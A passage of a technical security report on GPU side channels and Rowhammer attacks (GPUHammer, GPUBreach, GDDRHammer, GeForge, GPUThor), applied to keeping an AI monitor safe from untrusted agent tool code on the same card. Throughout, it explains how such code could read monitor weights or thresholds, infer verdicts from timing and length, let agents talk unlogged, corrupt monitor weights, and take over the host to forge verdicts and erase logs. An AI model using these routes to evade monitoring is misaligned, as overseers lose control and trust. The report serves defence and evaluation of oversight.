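The researchers opened all three "customer" accounts in the cloud tests themselves. In the laboratory, pauses between bits removed all errors at speeds up to about 18 kilobits per second. The third customer's training had little effect because the second-level TLB covers up to 64 GB of memory, so ordinary programs rarely need the shared level once they are running.

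A covert channel can leak data only if the sender can already read that data, so tool code alone could not use this channel to read the monitor's weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a trojan hidden in a machine-learning framework as the sender. At the cloud rate, a trojan in the monitor's inference software would take about 47 days to copy the 16 GB monitor, but it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than a hundredth of a second and a few alarm thresholds almost as quickly.

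The channel also matters if an operator runs two agents' tool code in separate partitions and expects the agents to communicate only through logged messages. At these rates, the agents could exchange roughly a page of text a second without any of it appearing in a transcript.

In a preliminary experiment without a cooperating sender, the researchers watched the shared TLB and correctly identified which of six machine-learning frameworks was running in another partition every time. They also built a defence that stopped the covert channel. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA replied that it had opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when the paper appeared in November 2023. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that the shared TLB also slows down programs in different partitions,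 which weakens MIG's promise of predictable performance.

### Timing effects across the cache partition

*Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, examined the second-level cache, which NVIDIA says MIG divides. The paper confirmed that a program in one partition of an H100 could not evict another partition's data from the cache. But it found interference from memory barriers, which make a GPU finish earlier memory operations before later ones.

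They ran a simple counting program in one partition, with NVIDIA's performance profiler attached, and tried various activities in the other. Ordinary reads and writes had no visible effect. When the second partition launched a GPU routine, freed memory, or started or ended a program, all of which trigger barriers, the profiler recorded extra cache requests in the first. An attacker usually can't run the profiler, but one type of load instruction also became slower whenever the other partition issued barriers.

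This works without help from the victim, because running a language model constantly launches routines. The researchers could tell which model was running and separate the time spent processing the input from the time spent generating the answer. From these durations they estimated the number of input and output tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and those counts can offer clues about the topic of a task.

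Tool code in the neighbouring partition might therefore detect when the monitor runs and how much it writes. If the monitor writes one word to approve an action and a paragraph to flag it, the length alone could reveal the verdict. Padding every verdict to the same length should hide that difference, but the tool code could still detect when the monitor was active.

Gu and colleagues reported the weakness to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report, asked for a three-month embargo and lifted it on October 13. They also informed AMD, whose MI300X has a comparable feature called Core Partitioned X-celerator (CPX), but they had no AMD GPUs to test and so could not check whether CPX has the same weakness. An operator considering CPX should also find out how it divides memory, since separate compute cores alone would not keep the tool code's data apart from the monitor's.

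### Would a partition contain a memory fault?

NVIDIA advertises "fault isolation", meaning that an application failing in one partition doesn't affect applications in the others. This claim covers crashes but doesn't establish what happens when tool code changes bits in memory.

If the memory hardware works as NVIDIA describes, MIG should block the most direct attack. Rowhammer acts only within a bank, each bank belongs to one memory channel, and Gu and colleagues describe each partition as having its own DRAM channels. Tool code could then activate only rows whose neighbours also belong to its partition, so it could not use Rowhammer to flip bits in the monitor's weights. Partitions may still share a memory chip, because one stack of HBM contains several channels.

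| Part of the card | What NVIDIA documents | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Second-level cache | separate for each partition | no evictions across partitions on an H100, but barriers cause delays |
| Last-level TLB | no details, but isolated paths through "the entire memory system" | shared on the A30 and A100 |
| Memory controllers and DRAM buses | separate for each partition | Zhang and colleagues accepted NVIDIA's evidence and did not test them |
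| Page tables | location under MIG not specified | in GPU memory, but not located relative to partitions |

The location of the page tables is the largest gap. Lin and colleagues found that on an RTX A6000, which has no partitions, the driver takes space for additional page tables from the same pool as users' data. If the driver does the same within each MIG partition, tool code could have its own page tables within range. A changed entry might then point to the monitor's partition, and the access could succeed if the hardware does not check the partition boundary again after translating the address. NVIDIA's description of separate paths suggests that the access would fail, but it does not address this case. MIG divides only the GPU, so it would not stop a changed entry from giving access to host memory.

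GPUBreach did not test MIG because it is mainly found on server cards with HBM, where there was no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack. MIG is now also available on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which uses GDDR7, according to BrainAI Pro. GDDR7 is a newer version of the memory type in which Lin and colleagues caused their errors.

Researchers could settle part of this without causing any memory errors. Zhang and colleagues have already used administrator rights to edit page-table entries on MIG-capable cards, and the same method could point an entry in one partition at a test page in another. If the access failed, the hardware would be enforcing the boundary independently of the page tables. If it succeeded, changing one bit in the right entry could be enough to cross the boundary.

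## GPUHammer: changing another user's model weights

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first published Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, which is a separate card with its own memory chips. The attack changed single bits in the memory of an RTX A6000 to damage image classifiers that another user was running on the same card. One changed bit cut the best classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The attacking program had an ordinary user's permissions and never wrote to the victim's memory.

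### The attacker's position

In the experiment, attacker and victim share the card under time-slicing, as two cloud customers might. The attacker can run its own GPU routines but has no administrator rights and no access to the victim's addresses. The page tables work correctly throughout but cannot prevent Rowhammer.

The attack also depends on ECC being off and on how the memory allocator, the software that hands out GPU memory to programs, reuses freed memory. The A6000 offers ECC, but systems leave it off by default because it takes up memory and slows the card down. According to Lin and colleagues, Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off from inside their virtual machines. The researchers assumed the RAPIDS Memory Manager, a common allocator in machine learning, which reuses freed memory immediately. This gave the attacker some influence over where the victim's weights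 went, so a weight could land on a memory cell the attacker already knew to be weak. An allocator that delays reuse or randomizes its order would make this harder but might use more memory. The researchers did not try the attack with CUDA's standard allocator, which waits longer before reusing memory.

Tool code that shares a card with the monitor under time-slicing on the example server is in the same position as this attacker. Lin and colleagues expect MIG to prevent the attack but did not test this.

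### Why it took until 2025

Researchers had been causing Rowhammer errors in CPU memory for a decade, but GPUs presented three further obstacles. First, NVIDIA does not publish which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, and even privileged software on the host can't look up a GPU's physical addresses. Second, each access to GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, up to four times as long as on a CPU, and the A6000 refreshed all of its rows about every 22 milliseconds, which leaves an attacker less time than CPU memory does. Third, the chips contained an undocumented defence similar to TRR.

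The researchers inferred the memory layout from timing measurements. They made up for the slow responses by issuing many accesses in parallel, which raised the activation rate to about five times that of a method copied directly from CPUs. They then bypassed the chips' defence. The weakest cell changed value after about 12,300 activations of a nearby row, close to the figure for DDR4.

They found eight weak bits in the four banks they tested, with at least one in every bank. The card has between 192 and 384 banks, depending on how its memory channels are configured, so if the other banks are similar, the card contains several hundred weak bits. Finding them with GPUHammer takes about 30 hours per bank, according to *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025).

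The same methods changed no bits on an RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, or on an A100, which uses HBM2e. Lin and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including different memory makers, variation between chips, and temperature. HBM2e also has error correction inside the chip, which could hide single changed bits. GPU memory is soldered to the card, so testing another sample means buying another GPU, and the researchers tested few. Their result shows that GDDR6 can be vulnerable but doesn't provide an estimate of how many GDDR6 cards are.

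### The arithmetic of one changed bit

The classifiers stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a format known as FP16. Each number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The exponent gives a power of two, and the mantissa gives the digits. For most values,

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

where S is the sign bit, E is the exponent field read as a whole number, and M is the mantissa read the same way. To store 0.5, a computer sets E to 14, or 01110 in binary, and M to 0. The top exponent bit is worth 16. If it changes from 0 to 1, E becomes 30 and the stored number becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The flip has multiplied the weight by 2^16.

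By the same arithmetic, a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and one between 1 and 2 becomes an invalid number. Weights of 2 or more already have a 1 in this position, but trained weights are usually much smaller, so nearly all of them have a 0 that could flip to 1. Six of the eight weak bits on the A6000 flipped from 0 to 1.

A layer of a neural network adds up many products of weights and inputs. If one weight is 32,768 and the others are below 1, its product can outweigh all the rest, and the distorted result carries into every later layer.

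Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five classifiers. The table shows their results and the effect each flip would have on a weight of 0.5.

| Bit that changes from 0 to 1 | 0.5 becomes | Average accuracy of the five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 71.26% |
| Top exponent bit (two different flips) | 32,768 | 0.08% and 0.09% |
| Mantissa bit worth 1/16 | 0.53125 | 71.24% |
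| Lowest mantissa bit, worth 1/1024 | about 0.5005 | 71.24% |

The test images belong to 1,000 categories, so random guessing would achieve 0.1% accuracy. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different, randomly chosen weight. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to reduce average accuracy by more than 99%, and two reduced it by a fifth.

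Most other changes to a weight are mild. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.5 into −0.5. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 makes the number smaller, and a network with millions of weights rarely depends on one of them. Only one of the 16 bits in an FP16 weight can multiply it by 65,536, and only when that bit changes from 0 to 1.

A 32-bit floating-point weight has eight exponent bits, and setting the top one multiplies the weight by 2^128. None of the eight weak bits was in that position, so the researchers could not do much damage to 32-bit models, though they expect a longer search would find a suitable bit. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that also has eight exponent bits. Its top exponent bit is in the same place as FP16's, so the two harmful flips on this card would presumably have hit it too, multiplying the weight by far more than in FP16.

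Storing weights as eight-bit integers limits the damage from a single bit flip. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes the format, in which each weight is a whole number between −128 and 127 that the software multiplies by a scaling factor. With a factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 50. Flipping its top bit gives −78, or a weight of −0.78, which is wrong but not enormous. But the scaling factor is usually a floating-point number shared by many weights, so a flip there can still do great harm. The format also doesn't stop an attacker who carefully chooses several flips. The attack in *BridgeHammer* (2026) targets models on graphics units built into CPUs and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The researchers evaluated their defence on 8-bit models.

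Researchers have also used chosen flips to weaken a language model's trained refusals, as Tahmasivand and colleagues report.

GPUHammer itself demonstrates a cruder attack, which corrupted weights at random and was tested only on image classifiers. A monitor damaged this way would probably produce nonsense. An operator can detect this by sending the monitor test transcripts at unpredictable times, some that should raise an alarm and some that should not. These tests would not reveal a backdoor unless one of the transcripts happened to contain the trigger.

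### Checksums, hashes and reloading

A more general defence is to check whether the weights have changed. The operator computes a short value from all the data in a known good copy and later compares it with the same calculation on the weights in memory. If the two values differ, the server reloads the model from a trusted copy. The simplest such value is a checksum, which is fast to compute but misses some combinations of changes that cancel out. For example, a plain sum of the stored numbers stays the same if a bit changes from 0 to 1 in one weight and the bit in the same position changes from 1 to 0 in another. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, makes it practically impossible to find different data with the same result.

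A check takes at least as long as reading the weights. The A6000 has a 384-bit connection to its memory, and each line carries 16 gigabits per second, which gives 768 GB per second. Reading the 16 GB of a monitor with 8 billion weights therefore takes about 21 milliseconds. One check a minute would use about 0.04% of the card's time, and one check a second about 2%. A full check before every token would roughly halve the speed of a model that serves one request at a time, because such a model already reads nearly all of its weights for each token.

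These figures assume that the GPU can hash as fast as it can read. Hashing on a CPU is much slower. SHA-256 takes several minutes for a 100 GB model, according to Spoczynski and Melara (2025) in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. *BridgeHammer*'s prototype took 206 milliseconds to hash 24.3 MiB of weights. At that rate, hashing the 16 GB monitor would take about two minutes. Spoczynski and Melara therefore propose hashing on the GPU. They claim this takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but the A6000 couldn't reach that speed because it requires memory faster than 1 TB per second. Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, with one for each part of the model and a single hash at the top, so that software can recheck one layer without reading the others.

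Reloading the weights takes longer than checking them. At 32 GB per second, the figure Spoczynski and Melara use for the link between host and GPU, copying 16 GB takes at least half a second, and longer if the data has to come from disk. If the attacker's program is still running and the weights are reloaded into the same location, the same bit may change again, so the server should stop that program first, or at least load the model somewhere else. The trusted copy also has to be out of the attacker's reach, so it can't be on the server's own disk if a container escape could have exposed that disk.

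### Changes between checks

Checking the weights only when the model loads can't detect later changes. *BridgeHammer*'s defence has this limit because it hashes the weights once, at deployment. In the GPUHammer experiment, 50 attempts took about half an hour, so eight attempts, enough to ruin the average classifier, took about five minutes. If an operator checked the weights every hour, a monitor could give worthless verdicts for most of the hour between checks.

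Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent checks can still be enough because Rowhammer attacks take so long, citing the 30 hours per bank as an example. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker can spend those hours searching its own memory for weak bits before the victim's weights are placed there. Once they are, the remaining work fits into time slices of a quarter of a second.

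Their own method can also run much more often. After each reply, *LM-Fix* gives the model a fixed test input, has it produce one token, and compares the values in its last layer with a stored reference. Only then does the user receive the reply. The researchers injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten model configurations. With a test input of 200 tokens, they measured the following:

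| Model and number format | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 mini, 8-bit integers | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating point | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit floating point | 96.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bfloat16 | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, FP16 | 91.1% | 1.0% |

The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. It also caught every published attack on refusals that the researchers tried, though they tried them on only one model. The method repairs a damaged model by recalculating the changed weights from stored redundant data, which is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. That data takes up between 1.9% and 5% of the model's memory.

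Unlike hashing, this approach tests the computation as well as the stored weights, so it would probably catch a change to the matrix library like the one in the GPUBreach experiments. But it requires the same input to give exactly the same values every time. On a busy server, results can differ slightly when the GPU processes several requests together, so an operator would have to run the test under fixed conditions to avoid false alarms.

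A hash of the weights does not cover the model's working values. Inference servers often store these values for text that many requests share, such as a monitor's standing instructions, and reuse them to save time. A changed bit in the stored values can affect every later request that uses them. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each stored block when the server saves it and again whenever a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

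*SANAI* (2026) repairs weights before the model uses them. It needs no extra memory because it hides error-correcting data inside the weights themselves, arranged according to a secret key. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, random bit errors at a rate of 8% left the protected model with a perplexity of 8.32 and the unprotected one with about a million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. An 8% error rate is far more damage than eight weak bits could cause, but random errors are easier to correct than errors an attacker has concentrated in one place. The key therefore spreads neighbouring weights across different groups.

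### A checker in the same memory

If a check's code and reference value are in memory that an attacker can alter, disabling the check may be easier than fooling it. Chen, Yuan and colleagues point out in *BitShield* that one changed bit in a jump instruction can make a program skip its own checksum test. They studied models compiled into standalone programs, where an attacker can also change the model's behaviour by altering its code instead of its weights.

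Their defence builds the code checksums into the model's own calculation, so it is hard to bypass the check without breaking the model. In their tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on the code from 100% to zero, and of attacks on the weights from about 96% to 7%. It added about 2% to the running time. The defence is designed for compiled models, but most language models run in general inference software with large shared libraries, where building checks into the calculation would take more work.

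*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) closes both gaps in hardware by adding a guard circuit to the accelerator chip that checks weights as they arrive from memory. The chip can begin calculating after a first check, but no result leaves it until the full check has succeeded. The guard and its keys stay on the chip, where changing bits in external memory can't affect them. For a model with 0.5 billion weights, the guard added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional guard that stores its check values separately. Embedding the checks changes some weights slightly, and perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average. The researchers evaluated a circuit design, which operators can't add to existing GPUs.

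With present hardware, an operator can at least move the comparison to another machine that has its own copy of the weights. The GPU hashes its weights and sends the result to that machine, which checks it against its own copy. If the other machine sends a new random number for the GPU to include in each hash, the server can't reuse an old correct answer. The hashing code still runs from GPU memory, but disabling it would probably produce a wrong answer or none, and the other machine can treat either as an alarm. This protects against stray bit flips and unsophisticated attackers, but not against an attacker who has used corrupted page tables to take over the whole GPU.

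### NVIDIA's notice and the case for ECC

The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA on January 15, 2025, and later to the large cloud providers. NVIDIA confirmed it. The company's *Security Notice* (2025), which The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025) dates to July 9, describes Rowhammer as an industry-wide DRAM issue. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA said the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design specification and system settings, and urged customers to turn on system-level ECC. The advice covers workstation and data-center cards from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, which adds that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw.

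ECC would have stopped this attack, because every change the researchers saw was a single bit, which ECC can correct. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It also uses 6.25% of the card's memory, or 3 GB of 48 GB. This overhead is somewhat higher than that of most of the software checks, but ECC covers everything in GPU memory, including page tables, library code and stored working values, and it works on every read.

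Operators should therefore turn ECC on for any card that runs untrusted code. Changing the setting requires a reboot, so a start-up script can check that ECC is on before any sandbox starts. A virtual machine that runs tool code should not be able to turn ECC off. Hashing the weights is still worthwhile with ECC on, because OSG (2026), a security notice for a research computing network, reports that ECC stopped GPUHammer but a later attack, GPUThor, overwhelmed it.

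## GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge: from a flipped bit to all memory

The attacker in the GPUHammer experiment could only change bits in another user's model weights, which was enough to ruin the model but not to read it. In the spring of 2026, three teams described attacks that change bits in the GPU's page tables instead. These attacks are more serious because an ordinary program that gains control of the page tables can read and write everything in the card's memory, including weights, a monitor's code and other users' keys. All three teams also reached the host's memory from the card.

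The attacks are called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, and the teams presented them at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

### How one changed entry opens the whole card

A page table entry contains the number of a physical page in binary, so flipping one bit of that number adds or subtracts a power of two. Suppose an entry holds page number 6, or 0110. If the first bit flips to 1, the entry holds 1110, or 14. The program that uses this entry then reaches page 14, although the driver gave it page 6. The GPU's memory management unit does not detect the change because it has no other copy of the entry to compare it with.

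Access to one wrong page is of little use by itself. In GPUBreach, the first changed entry was likely to lead to an invalid page or to another user's data, so the attacker had to keep trying. The attack becomes powerful when the wrong page contains one of the attacker's own page tables, because the attacker's program can then write to that table as if it were ordinary data. By changing the table's entries, the program can give itself access to any memory without further bit flips.

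| Stage | Where the program's memory access leads |
|---|---|
| Before the flip | address → entry → the program's own page |
| After the flip | address → changed entry → a page table |
| After the program rewrites that table | another address → rewritten entry → any page on the card |

GPUBreach and GDDRHammer both work this way. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacked one level higher. The GPU's tables form a tree in which page directory entries point to page tables, and page table entries point to pages. Flipping a single bit in a directory entry made the GPU accept data written by the attacker as a page table, which gave the attacker the same control over the card.

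NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from users' data, which should put them out of Rowhammer's range. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about GDDRHammer and GeForge, attributes GDDRHammer's success to a weakness in the default memory allocator that breaks this separation. GPUBreach and GeForge also placed page tables on weak memory cells. The driver stored page tables and data apart for convenience, and nothing enforced the separation.

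### How many cards have weak bits

GPUHammer's eight weak bits all came from one RTX A6000, which might have been unusually vulnerable. For GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA workstation cards, all with Samsung memory. Rowhammer flipped bits on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000 cards but on none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. According to the paper, the Ada cards use GDDR6X, a faster variety of GDDR6. The researchers could not explain the difference in results because the manufacturers do not publish how these chips are protected against Rowhammer.

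A card that shows no bit flips under one attack method may still be vulnerable to another. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card with GDDR6 memory. Wan and colleagues later used a different access pattern on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card from the same series, and found more than 1,100 vulnerable bits.

That count comes from the researchers' slides. Tom's Hardware gives the exact figure as 1,171 and also reports 202 for an RTX A6000, which the slides do not include.

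On the 16 vulnerable A6000 cards, Hu and colleagues found an average of 129 weak bits per memory bank. They describe this as 64 times the earlier result of two per bank, but that result came from different cards. When they ran the GPUHammer code on their own cards, it found 44 weak bits per gigabyte, while their method found 1,032, or about 23 times as many. The cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 weak bits per gigabyte.

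With 384 banks, an average card would contain roughly 50,000 weak bits. On the card the researchers examined most closely, 347 of 379 weak bits changed from 0 to 1, the direction that most damages a weight. So corrupting models as GPUHammer did is also much easier than the first experiment suggested.

Only some weak bits are useful against page tables, because the flip has to hit the right part of an entry. In the GDDRHammer experiments, 9.2% of the changed bits qualified, which would come to about 4,500 on the average card, and an attacker needs only one. The researchers found an average of 4.65 weak bits per hour, so finding a usable one would take about two hours and 20 minutes on average. That would range from about half an hour on the most vulnerable card to more than nine hours on the least vulnerable. Once they had chosen a bit, the attack took 63.2 seconds on average over 100 trials.

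Limiting GPU jobs to a few minutes makes this search harder but does not rule it out, since an attacker may be able to spread the search over several jobs.

### Weights, keys and library code

Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach on an RTX A6000 that attacker and victim shared by time-slicing. The language model's weights were an easy target because they stay in GPU memory as long as the inference server runs. The attack could read 2 MB in at most 0.3 milliseconds. At that rate, reading the 16 GB monitor from the earlier example would take a few seconds.

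Sending the 16 GB copy off the machine takes longer, a little over two minutes at one gigabit per second. Blocking the sandbox's network access would keep the weights on the server, but only until the attacker took over the host and its network connection too.

Cryptographic keys are harder to steal. The researchers attacked cuPQC, an NVIDIA library for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Each key was in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds, while reading the whole memory took more than ten seconds, so they first had to work out where the keys were likely to appear. They then recovered the complete private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. This rate is low, but a service that exchanges keys all day gives an attacker many attempts.

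NVIDIA's software overwrote the memory with zeros after each exchange, but the attacker read the keys while they were still in use. Keys that sign log entries or authenticate a monitor's verdicts should not be on a card that tool code can use.

In the third experiment, changing NVIDIA's matrix library left five image classifiers no more accurate than random guessing. The library contains 5,436 branch instructions. Trying 1,000 random changes over 24 hours found none that harmed all the models, but a systematic search found one in less than two hours.

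The researchers ran that search on only one of the five classifiers, and the change they found ruined the other four as well. An attacker would need to know which version of the library the victim uses but nothing about the victim's model, so keeping a monitor's weights and design secret would not protect it. Users have no ordinary way to inspect the code in GPU memory, so the operator would have to detect the damage by running the monitor on test transcripts and checking its answers.

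### From the card to the host

GPU page table entries can also point to host memory, so an attacker who can write them can mark one as a host page and choose its address. The GPU then fetches the data by DMA, and what the attacker can reach depends on whether the IOMMU is on.

With the IOMMU off, the address in the entry is a physical address in host memory, so the attacker can read and write all of that memory. Hu and colleagues report this access for GDDRHammer. Wan and colleagues list the same access for GeForge when there is no IOMMU, and they went on to gain root, the administrator account with full control of a Linux machine.

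With the IOMMU on, the attacker can no longer read the monitor's program or the log directly, but can still reach the buffers in host memory that the driver and the GPU use to exchange messages.

GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU through these buffers. The privileged parts of the GPU, such as its management processor, write messages there for the driver to read, and the driver was designed on the assumption that nothing else can write to them. An attacker who controls the page tables can write false messages there, and the driver acts on them as if the card's firmware had sent them. Lin and colleagues used such messages to make the driver write outside the memory reserved for its data, which let them gain root. The IOMMU worked correctly, but it didn't stop the attack because the GPU had permission to write to those buffers.

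| Route into the host | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|
| Address host memory directly (GDDRHammer, GeForge) | all host memory | only the driver's shared buffers |
| Mislead the driver through its shared buffers (GPUBreach) | control of the host | control of the host |

This last step requires some knowledge of where the kernel is in host memory. Linux randomizes its location, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could find it with methods from earlier work.

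Operators should still turn the IOMMU on, because it blocks the easier attack. They also need to check that it is on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) states that BIOS settings leave it off by default, although NVIDIA and AMD recommend using it. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which wrongly implies that disabling it makes the attack harder.

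### Two claims to be first

Hu and colleagues present GDDRHammer as the first Rowhammer attack to cross from a GPU to a CPU's memory, and say it completely compromises the machine. In their demonstration, the attacking program read and overwrote a secret that a victim program kept in host memory. The victim printed the secret's address to make the test easier to verify, but a real attacker would have to find the secret, for example by searching memory for recognisable values.

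The GPUBreach paper claims the first full-system takeover through Rowhammer on a discrete GPU, which implies that GDDRHammer achieved less than its paper claims. According to Schneier on Security, the researchers said that GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, unlike the other two attacks. Lin and colleagues explain that with the IOMMU on, an attacker-controlled GPU can reach only the driver's buffers. By that account, GDDRHammer can access "all" host memory only on machines where the IOMMU is off.

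The two accounts are compatible if the IOMMU was off on Hu and colleagues' test machine. They specify the ECC setting and page size in their threat model but do not mention the IOMMU. With the IOMMU off, their broader claim is reasonable, although they demonstrated only reading and writing memory. The kernel keeps its record of which programs have administrator rights in host memory, so a program that can write anywhere in that memory can give itself those rights. Only GPUBreach demonstrates a way to take over a host with the IOMMU on.

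### A monitor on the captured host

An attacker with root has the same power over the oversight state as one who has escaped from a container. The attacker can leave the monitor running and replace its verdicts before they reach the harness. This is worse than stopping the monitor, because a harness that halts when the monitor stops responding would keep running.

Moving the tool code to a second GPU in the same server puts the weights out of reach of the attacker's page tables. But if that GPU has weak bits, the attacker can still use it to take over the host, whose driver controls both GPUs. gVisor doesn't block this attack, because the false messages reach the driver through DMA buffers that gVisor doesn't check.

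Passing the second card through to a virtual machine should help more, because the driver that reads the card's messages runs inside that virtual machine instead of on the host. This is an inference from how passthrough works, since Lin and colleagues focused on cards connected directly to the host, in workstations and container servers.

Tool code without GPU access can't start any of these attacks, so operators should keep the GPU out of an agent's sandbox unless the agent needs it.

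When tool code needs a GPU on the monitor's host, it matters how often the server sends its log to another machine. In the GDDRHammer trials, an attacker who already knew a usable weak bit needed about a minute to reach host memory. If the server sends its log every five minutes, the attacker may be able to erase the record of the attack before it is sent. Changes on the server can't affect entries it has already sent, but anything it sends after the takeover may be false.

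GPUBreach leaves one visible trace, a GPU that doesn't work normally until it is reset, because the attack corrupts the queue of messages between the card and the driver. The host keeps running. Operators should treat an unexpected GPU failure as a possible attack whenever untrusted code was using the card. The alarm has to come from another machine, because an attacker with root can disable any alarm on the host.

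### Where the attacks have not been shown to work

GDDRHammer and GPUBreach both assume that ECC is off. This is realistic, since GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Lin and colleagues later attacked ECC-protected cards in *GPUThor*. Hu and colleagues describe ECC as an option on workstation cards, so an operator who uses a desktop card should first check whether it has ECC.

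All the cards on which the three teams report changed bits use GDDR6. Nobody in these experiments changed a page table in HBM.

Lin and colleagues list the settings in which GPUBreach applies:

| Setting | Does GPUBreach work with it on? |
|---|---|
| ECC | no |
| IOMMU | yes |
| Multi-Process Service | yes |
| Multi-Instance GPU | unknown |
| Confidential computing | unknown |

"Unknown" means that the researchers did not test the setting, so it offers little reassurance to an operator who relies on MIG or confidential computing. GPUBreach needs Unified Virtual Memory, an NVIDIA feature that gives the CPU and GPU a common set of addresses. This feature is available under both MIG and confidential computing, so at least one of the attack's requirements is met there.

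Turning off Unified Virtual Memory would stop GPUBreach as published. (The paper's table of settings appears to have this column reversed, but its text clearly states that the attack requires the feature.) Turning it off would be a poor general defence, because GDDRHammer reached the page tables through ordinary memory allocation with the default page size. Some programs also depend on the feature.

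The driver weakness affects more GPUs than the memory weakness does. The researchers tested the last step of GPUBreach, taking over the host, on an RTX 3080 laptop card and an L4, a server card of the Ada generation. They could not cause Rowhammer errors on either card, so they simulated the bit flips. The takeover worked on both. An attacker who finds any other way to control the GPU's page tables can exploit the driver just as easily.

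### Treating the GPU's messages as untrusted

To prevent this last step, the driver should treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted input. Lin and colleagues propose that the driver copy each message to a separate buffer and check it there before using it. For example, the driver should reject a message that gives a length greater than the space available.

The driver has to copy a message before checking it because the GPU can still write to the shared buffer. If the driver checked the message in place and then read it again, an attacker could change it in between. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit had the same kind of flaw in its handling of file paths.

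Some of the driver's code contains checks on values from the GPU, but the researchers found that these are debugging checks, which NVIDIA leaves out of its release versions. Restoring them would be a start, but developers would still have to decide what counts as a valid value at each of the dozens of unchecked places in the driver.

Operating system developers had been warned about trusting devices before GPUBreach. *Thunderclap*, which Lin and colleagues cite, showed that a custom-built device connected to a computer could exploit the operating system by DMA, even with the IOMMU on. That attack required someone to plug in hardware, whereas GPUBreach needs only a program that is allowed to use a GPU already in the machine.

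Checking the messages would protect the host but not the card, where an attacker could still read the weights in GPU memory and alter a monitor running on the same card. The checks also wouldn't help on a machine with the IOMMU off, where an attacker can write to host memory without going through the driver. To protect the card, NVIDIA would have to prevent or detect changes to page tables, for instance by keeping the tables physically separate from users' data.

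In a comment to The Hacker News (2026), GPUBreach researcher Gururaj Saileshwar attributed the host takeover to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver". NVIDIA can fix such bugs with a software update.

The GPUBreach paper does not indicate that NVIDIA has adopted the repair. The researchers reported their attack to NVIDIA on November 11, 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice, and it advised the GDDRHammer team to turn on ECC. In the replies the papers report, NVIDIA does not promise to change the driver.

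Lin and colleagues confirmed that the last step of their attack works on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. Operators with a newer version should ask NVIDIA whether the driver validates messages from the GPU, or check the open-source version of the driver that NVIDIA publishes. Unless they confirm the fix, they should assume that untrusted code with access to a vulnerable card can take over the host.

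## GPUThor: defeating error correction

GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer targeted cards with error correction (ECC) off, so NVIDIA's advice to turn it on was sound at the time. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published GPUThor, a Rowhammer attack that flips so many bits that some fall too close together for ECC to repair. On an RTX A6000 with ECC on, they crashed the card about once an hour and, after four days of preparation, took control of the host. With ECC off, an ordinary program on the same card gained control of the page tables in about a minute.

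### How a code repairs one bit and gets three wrong

The usual kind of ECC corrects one changed bit in a block of data and detects two. Engineers call it SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. The extended Hamming code is a small example that stores four data bits in an eight-bit word. Number the positions in the word from 1 to 8. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the other four positions hold check bits. The encoder chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

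- check 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- whole word: all eight positions

A check fails if its group contains an odd number of 1s. If exactly one of the first seven bits has changed, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position. The whole-word check shows whether the number of changed bits is odd or even.

Take the data 1011, which the code stores as 01100110.

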